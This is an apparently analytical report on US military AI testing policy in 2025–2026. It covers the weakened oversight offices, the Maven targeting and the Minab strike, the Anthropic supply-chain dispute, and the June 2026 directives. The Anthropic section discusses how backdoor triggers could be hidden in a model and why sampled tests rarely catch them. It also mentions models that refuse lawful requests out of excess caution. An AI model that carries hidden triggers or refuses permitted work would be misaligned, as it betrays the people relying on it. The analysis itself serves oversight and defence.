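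The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to almost six. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they had to oversee more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also feared that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route. The workload figures support the staff's account, although staff in a shrinking office have an interest in stressing the damage. GAO also found that the changes had simplified some processes. Staffing has partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

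Former officials said that halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office might weaken its second opinions without affecting safety (Defense One, 2025, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*). The military services still run the tests, and the office mainly checks their plans and conclusions. But the office also wrote the 2024 manual for testing AI, which still needs a counterpart for chatbots. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

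Outsiders also have less information now. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them.

### The AI office moves down a level

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to him. He wanted research and deployment under one official so that the Pentagon could deliver AI faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the JAIC, as saying the move signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move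 had helped the office work faster.

Later events support Mapes on whether AI is a priority, but the greater risk was to testing. The same under secretary now oversees both the office that writes guidance on testing AI and, since January 2026, a board that can waive test requirements.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth created that board in the AI strategy he signed for the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, and the 2023 version had also called for rapid adoption of commercial models, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out. The 2026 version set much tighter deadlines.

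It directs the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, network authorisation, contracting and hiring. The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that, in a speech three days later, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

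The board appears able to waive the requirements of the 2024 test manual, though not the statutory limit on producing major weapons before operational testing. Congress's assessment framework, under section 1533, is not due until June 2027. Until then, much of what governs the testing of military AI can be waived.

The strategy does include some evaluation. It directs the CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation" and calls for troops to try AI in the field and report back within days. Projects must also measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, and future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. An error rate could count as an effect on the mission, but the strategy does not call for one.

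### Is slowness the greater risk?

Hegseth's argument has considerable merit. Delay also carries risks, because troops keep using older systems while testers work. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to authorise software for its networks. If a supplier replaces its model every four months, a six-month process always approves a model that has already been replaced. With a 30-day limit, troops would have the newest model for about three months out of every four.

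China may also be moving quickly. The think tank CNAS (2026) considers the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and notes that the Chinese military has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. Heavy use can also reveal rare failures that tests miss. And a model should be compared with the tired analyst or outdated software it would replace, both of which make mistakes.

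Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the use. A test is worth waiting for if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *B* × *t*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a serious failure without and with the test, *H* is the harm it would do, *B* is the benefit of the new system per month, and *t* is the delay in months. Suppose a chat assistant would save 10,000 hours of office work a month. A three-month test would cut the chance of a failure costing 50,000 hours from 10 to 2 per cent. The test prevents an expected loss of 4,000 hours but costs 30,000, so the office should skip it or find a quicker one. With a targeting aid, the harm includes dead civilians, and one fault may affect hundreds of targets before anyone notices.

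Hegseth's sentence covers both cases and sets no limit on how imperfect "imperfect alignment" may be. Every model sometimes departs from what its users intend, so almost any defect could fit the phrase.

Former officials had made the opposing case before the strategy appeared. In April 2025 Shanahan said that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. After the cut to the test office, two of its former directors warned of "catastrophic failures" in combat. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, give the example of a drone that cannot connect through a particular network under certain conditions. If testing misses the fault, it could disable a whole chain of sensors and weapons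 during a mission. They want continuous testing and more automation rather than the old test sequence, but they object to dismissing human testers before reliable tools exist to replace them.

Schmidt and Guertin add that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. That is plausible for weapons but less so for office software such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website, which had more than two million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

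People can also trust a system too much. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. But the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case better supports testing crews and machines together than testing for longer.

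Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, suggests matching the test to the risk. Chatbots and other office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and targeting systems, where a mistake could kill, would go through the full process even if it took longer than the 30-day goal. Most software would still meet that goal.

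### An evaluation harness

Some parts of the Pentagon were trying to make testing faster instead of waiving it. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes a system that could test any supplier's AI, on classified and isolated networks as well as ordinary ones, and take in new models automatically. The request also covers government benchmarks that are hard for suppliers to game.

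The harness must compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. The request also includes measures of workload and usability. An earlier test of Maven helps explain why all three comparisons are needed. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Neither figure shows whether analysts should use Maven. It would be valuable, despite its poor score alone, if analysts scored 90 per cent with its help. If they scored 75 per cent, it would be leading them into mistakes, although it might still be worth using if it saved enough time.

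It also calls for tests under "operational stress and network degradation". A headquarters assistant that runs in a distant data centre may work well until jamming cuts the connection. Testers could slow the link, drop some messages and then cut the connection, repeating the same sequence for each supplier's assistant. They would learn whether each assistant warns users when its information is out of date.

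Finally, the harness must automatically attack models with hostile prompts and known attack patterns, which would let testers recheck every new version within hours. Testing only against known attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the automated attacks would work best as a first filter, with human red teams concentrating on the most important systems.

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the Pentagon also wanted results that decision-makers could easily understand, including what counts as a good score. All of this describes what officials wanted to buy, not what they could already do. Companies had less than two weeks to respond.

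### What clearance for GenAI.mil means

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and planned to offer it to more than three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would join that month, but the Pentagon did not announce its addition until 31 August, when it also announced OpenAI's ChatGPT. The first demonstrations of the strategy's seven priority projects, due in July, were also late, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

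*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that all three products have Impact Level 5 clearance, which covers computing environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Like other security approvals, this clearance does not show that a product's output is accurate, for example that ChatGPT will correctly add up the fuel in a supply schedule.

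The same gap matters more on classified networks. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. It is unclear how thoroughly it tested their models for the work they would do there. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match, and that it relies on benchmarks the suppliers provide. They would let officials grant provisional security approval quickly, as long as a separate team still had to show how well the model does the job. This division seems sensible because continuous monitoring can catch some security problems after a model is installed, but the military may not discover a wrong target until after the strike.

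### GAO's findings in October 2026

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is the obvious place for some of this work. GAO says its task is to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

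The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by the same month. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The services and agencies do most of the testing, and the division's three people give them methods and guidance. That work was also behind, with 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 responsible AI plan unfinished in April.

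GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one use of AI each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified their system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment. These ten selected cases cannot show how common the gaps are across the Pentagon.

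Some of these problems predate the January strategy, which demanded more speed from an oversight system that was already weak. GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025. The council that coordinates responsible AI work had stopped meeting in late 2024, while Biden was still president, and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed the pause on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

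GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. As of late October, GAO still listed both as open, with no completion date.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how much could depend on such oversight. Maven had grown from a tool for marking objects in drone video into a targeting system that ran on Palantir software. American commanders used it with Anthropic's Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. One American strike during the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people, including 120 children.

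AI's part in that strike is disputed. Kane and Chaudhry judge that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. Press reports citing American officials also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

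These explanations could overlap. If an outdated record lists a school as a military building, software can process the record correctly and still help send a missile to the school. A test of the recogniser's precision and recall would not catch this, because the recogniser may have identified the building correctly. Testers would have to examine the whole process. For example, they could run an exercise in which they slip 20 outdated records into the database and count how many the staff catch at wartime speed.

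Speed matters because it limits how long people can spend on each target. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but that alone does not prove that anyone rushed. If 50 people were reviewing targets at any one time, they could spend 72 minutes on each. But intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, which would give the same 50 people three minutes for each.

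A single strike cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. The Pentagon could still estimate how often targets were misidentified by having independent analysts check a random sample of the campaign's 13,000 strikes. If they checked 299 and found no misidentified target, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, though a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 130 strikes on the wrong target.

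## Who controls a model the military depends on: the Anthropic dispute, 2026

The Iran campaign began one day after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Commanders could still use Claude to help choose targets, because the order gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. The dispute behind the order was over whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its model, and whether insisting on limits makes the supplier a security risk.

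### How a contract dispute became a security case

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

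In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for permission to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

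On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump issued his order and Hegseth announced the designation, both on social media. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, a ban that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute.

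### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, whether the company sells them directly or through another contractor. Hegseth issued two under separate statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026).

The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code from foreign suppliers. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which milder measures the department considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

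The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An excluded company has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The act can reach further than section 3252, potentially covering all federal contracts, as the legal site Lawfare noted.

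Lawfare identified only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government typically reserves such labels for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It is hard to say what is typical from one public precedent, but the 2010 law was plainly written to guard against hostile outsiders.

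### The case for treating a supplier's terms as a risk

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and described the usage terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto".

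In the later lawsuit, Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

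The first example is more troubling because a commander with a missile ten minutes away cannot wait for a company to respond. Even if the software would obey any order, a contract can also limit the military, because officers who respect it have to stop using the software where the contract forbids it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that this kind of vendor control creates operational uncertainty when a mission depends on the vendor. In June, NSPM-11 added a rule against vendor interference.

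Anthropic replied that openly negotiated terms are not sabotage, and that the Pentagon could buy another model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company also argued that the designation punished it for criticising the government. The point about open negotiation is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, since a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to accept the military's terms quietly. The option of buying another model is a weaker answer to the worry about dependence, because replacing a model takes months and the war began within two days of Amodei's refusal.

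### What a supplier can do on a classified network

The supplier's power over a model depends on who runs it. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that monitor activity live and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It delivers each finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there.

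| Power | What Anthropic can do after delivery | How the Pentagon could check or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or remote changes | Nothing, because it has no access to the running model | Inspect the network for outside connections |
| Monitoring | Nothing, because it cannot see prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records | Inspect the network for outgoing data |
| Refusals | Nothing new, but training before delivery may have taught the model to refuse | Run the requests that troops will make |
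| Updates | Offer a new model, which the Pentagon can reject | Test the new model and keep the old one |
| Withholding later models | Decline to sell them | Keep a second supplier ready |

The account of Anthropic's access comes from its own executives, who have an interest in downplaying the company's power. But the government offered no evidence against their account in the California case. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of the model.

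The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble its intended work and compare its answers with those from people and earlier models. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The federal court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's evidence showing that these tests would miss a planted vulnerability.

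That settled the point in court, but the engineering problem remains. Suppose a new model refuses 2 per cent of lawful military requests because its training made it too cautious. A test of 299 representative requests would reveal at least one refusal with a probability of

1 − 0.98²⁹⁹ ≈ 99.8 per cent

If the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one request in a million, the same test would have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of including the trigger, and even 100,000 requests would have only a 9.5 per cent chance. If troops sent a million requests a day, the trigger would appear about once a day. Testers would need about three million requests for a 95 per cent chance of including it, and they would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

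A saboteur could also use a long code that never appears by chance as the trigger. Someone would then have to get the code onto the closed network, perhaps inside a document that analysts give to the model. A date would be easier to deliver, but testers could look for it by changing the date they give the model. Such tests reduce the risk but don't rule it out, and IARPA's backdoor programme found no detector that could rule it out for large language models.

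The Pentagon had other ways to limit the danger. It could have kept the version it had already tested, refused updates during the dispute, and used a cryptographic hash to confirm that nobody had changed the file. It could also have restricted which systems Claude could control. A frozen model would have fallen behind newer ones, but it would have given officials time to find a replacement. The Pentagon later moved to eight suppliers on its most highly classified networks, which also reduces the harm any one of them can do by withdrawing.

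Having more suppliers does not remove the risk of backdoors, though. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier technically than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. Trust is a legitimate part of a security assessment when tests cannot settle whether a model is safe. Congress banned DeepSeek on that basis, without proof of a backdoor. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, whereas the main evidence against Anthropic was that it had publicly disagreed with its customer.

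Government lawyers told the California court that the designation still allowed a contractor to use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. A poisoned model could hide flaws in that software, so it would be odd for the Pentagon to allow this use if it really feared poisoning.

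### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts, not at a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign that task to the intelligence under secretary. The record contained no discussion of milder measures.

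Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin found that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them beforehand. The Pentagon could still use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

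Some of Lin's evidence of pretext is stronger than the rest. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why new contract language would reassure someone who feared secret sabotage. Lin also thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, since using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential. This argument is less persuasive, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when its product is essential.

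In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

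According to the Chinese financial journalist 杨 in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the majority did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, but held that the 2018 act, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly, doesn't require one. It also considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the majority's view that Anthropic fell within the act's definition.

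The two courts could disagree about motive without contradicting each other, because they applied different statutes. Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile, since the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted within constitutional limits, while Lin found that the government had violated two amendments in the same dispute.

The appeals court's reading could affect many other suppliers. Almost every software company has terms of use and could slip something harmful into its next version. If a designation requires no sign of ill will, officials could apply it to a company that merely bargains hard. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for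 a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's wording pointed to different threats. The court had reason to defer to officials, however, because judges are poorly placed to decide in wartime which supplier a commander can rely on.

### What remains in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three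 major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have acted on the petition since.

For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies from the wider bans. The export controls the government placed on Anthropic's models in June were a separate matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, describes a defence bill pending in Congress that would forbid designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

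The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. In April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, the company's new model with advanced cyber skills, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the section 4713 designation was in force. The six-month transition does not explain why an agency would start using a new model, though it might explain why an office kept an old Claude model.

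Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that the NSA may have decided that a model so good at finding software flaws was worth the risk if it was kept off systems that command troops. But restricting where a model runs is a less intrusive measure than excluding its maker, and section 3252 required Hegseth to consider such measures first.

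## The June 2026 directives: a classified benchmark and new testing rules

Mythos also changed how the White House approached testing. In 2025 the administration had treated AI mainly as a race against China, in which the government's job was to remove obstacles for companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed two directives that gave the government a larger role. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, covers commercial models that are unusually good at hacking, and NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, covers the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use.

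### Why the White House changed its mind

Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An unknown flaw is more useful to an attacker than a known one because nobody has written a fix for it. Anthropic delayed the public release and gave a preview version to 150 important organisations in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals and foreign states found them.

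The delay could help only temporarily. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would have them before long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already out. Anthropic had also delayed voluntarily, and the next company to build such a model might not do the same.

Officials disagreed about who should test these models. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to do it, according to Nextgov/FCW's May article *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, which cited The Washington Post. Commerce had a good claim because its testing center, CAISI, had been testing commercial models since 2024 and had agreements with five major developers. But CAISI had a small budget, and the NSA knows attack methods that civilians have never seen. Representative Jim Himes, the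 senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, but he also wanted a role for Commerce.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. If the agency gets the model early, it may be tempted to keep some of the flaws secret for its own use.

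An early draft of the order included a voluntary 90-day review period. Trump rejected that version in May, a few hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's gonna get in the way" of America's lead. The final order allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

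Sacks's argument is plausible. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters of the time before the next one arrives, and a 30-day wait only a quarter. The company could also run its own final checks during those 30 days, so the real delay might be close to zero. But a company that is still adjusting its model during the review may release something different from what the government saw.

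### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

In its section on frontier models, the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber agency, CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the new system. The order lists the Commerce Department only among those to consult, although Biden's memorandum had made it the industry's main contact through its testing institute.

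The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has input on the system's design, but the order does not give it a named role in decisions about individual models.

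The benchmark is a better trigger than the computing-power threshold in Biden's 2023 order because it measures the dangerous skill directly. But a company could report its computing plans before training began, while testers can run a benchmark only once they have a model. Unlike the 2023 order, which required companies to report, the new one does not require them to do anything.

It is also narrower. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, however dangerous it was.

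The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, among other things;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

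Under the order, the access lasts for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Breaking Defense instead places the 30 days before public release, and Klare mentions a review before public release without giving its length. The Congressional Research Service follows the order's wording.

Suppose a company plans to give a model to banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. The order's wording counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the government could have the model from 1 September, a month before anyone else outside the company. If the 30 days ran back from public release, the government would get it on 16 October, 15 days after the banks. The wording is also unclear about how the rule applies to companies that release a model to everyone at once, because there is no partner release to count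 back from.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model for two days would still be within the framework. The order also sets no minimum for the partners' head start, which may matter more for security because the partners include organisations that have to repair their own software. If a model finds 3,000 flaws and the partners can repair 50 a day, a public release after 30 days would leave half the flaws open.

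The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. Without coordination, 150 organisations using the same model on the same popular software might report the same flaw 150 times. But the order doesn't require agencies with early access to pass on the flaws they find. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

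Finally, the order says its frontier model section may not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This offers developers only limited reassurance, because the clause restricts what officials can do under that section but leaves their powers under other laws in place. Later in June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model, so a company deciding whether to volunteer may well wonder what will happen if it refuses. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order.

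### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company is training a model called Heron that seems to be very good at finding software flaws.

| Stage | What happens | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks | The company asks whether Heron is likely to count as covered | Yes |
| Benchmark | The NSA measures Heron's hacking skills | It can withhold Heron before release, but may be unable to prevent tests afterwards |
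| Designation | The NSA director decides whether Heron is a covered frontier model | No |
| Explanation | Officials share the assessment with the company "as appropriate" | Officials decide, and the company cannot insist on seeing it |
| Government access | Agencies use Heron for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Choice of partners | The company and the government choose who gets Heron early | Yes |
| Release | Heron goes to the partners and then, if the company wishes, to the public | The order gives the government no power to stop or require it |

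The benchmark is secret, so these numbers are invented. Suppose it contains 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60, and Heron has a 55 per cent chance of solving each task. Heron should fall short, but if the tasks are independent, it will solve 60 or more by chance about 18 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 240, the chance of a mistaken designation falls to about 2.5 per cent. Other choices could matter even more, such as whether Heron gets one attempt at each task or ten, and whether the company has switched off Heron's refusals.

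If the benchmark were public, the company could notice that the test had only 100 tasks and ask for a retest. Because it is classified, the company may learn the result without learning how the NSA reached it, and the order sets out no way to appeal. Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, objected to this in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label."

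Koopman is right about the text, but the order imposes no penalty or duties on models that get the label. The label could help sales, because the order directs Homeland Security to make it easier for agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get suitable security tools, including covered models. His concern makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. Customers might avoid a model the NSA marked as dangerous, or Congress might later attach obligations to a category whose boundary only the government knows.

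There are also good reasons for secrecy. A useful benchmark might include flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing those would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks. The NSA could keep the tasks secret and still tell each company how many there were, how many attempts its model got and how uncertain the score was.

Government agencies then get access to Heron, but the order does not specify what they should do with it during those 30 days. They might test its safeguards, use it to search government networks for flaws, or do both. The order also sets no standard that Heron must meet before release, so the company could receive an alarming report on day 29 and release the model to its partners on day 30 without violating the order.

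The Congressional Research Service said the system could miss a dangerous model if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warned that putting sensitive details of many companies' models into government systems creates a target for spies. A participating company may face probing questions about its model's design, training data and red-team results, details a rival would like to have.

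The order does not limit designation to American models, so the NSA director could presumably designate a Chinese model whose developer has published its weights. But early access and trusted partners are no help once anyone can download the model. If the threshold stays the same while models improve, a growing share of the models above it may have published weights. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed how quickly such models can catch up.

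### What NSPM-11 asks of the government's own AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers where possible and build their own where necessary. Assurance covers testing, security and control over suppliers. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI is used lawfully, and prohibits using it to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

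The assurance pillar requires AI to have four qualities, and the memorandum defines each in one sentence. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Testers already know how to check this. For example, they could run the truck recogniser on 299 independent scenes of the kind it was built for and accept no failures.

Robustness means maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. For a system that recognises trucks, testers would add snow, smoke and perhaps trucks that an enemy has painted. The definition doesn't specify the level, so a recogniser whose recall drops from 80 to 60 per cent in snow might pass or fail, depending on who judges it.

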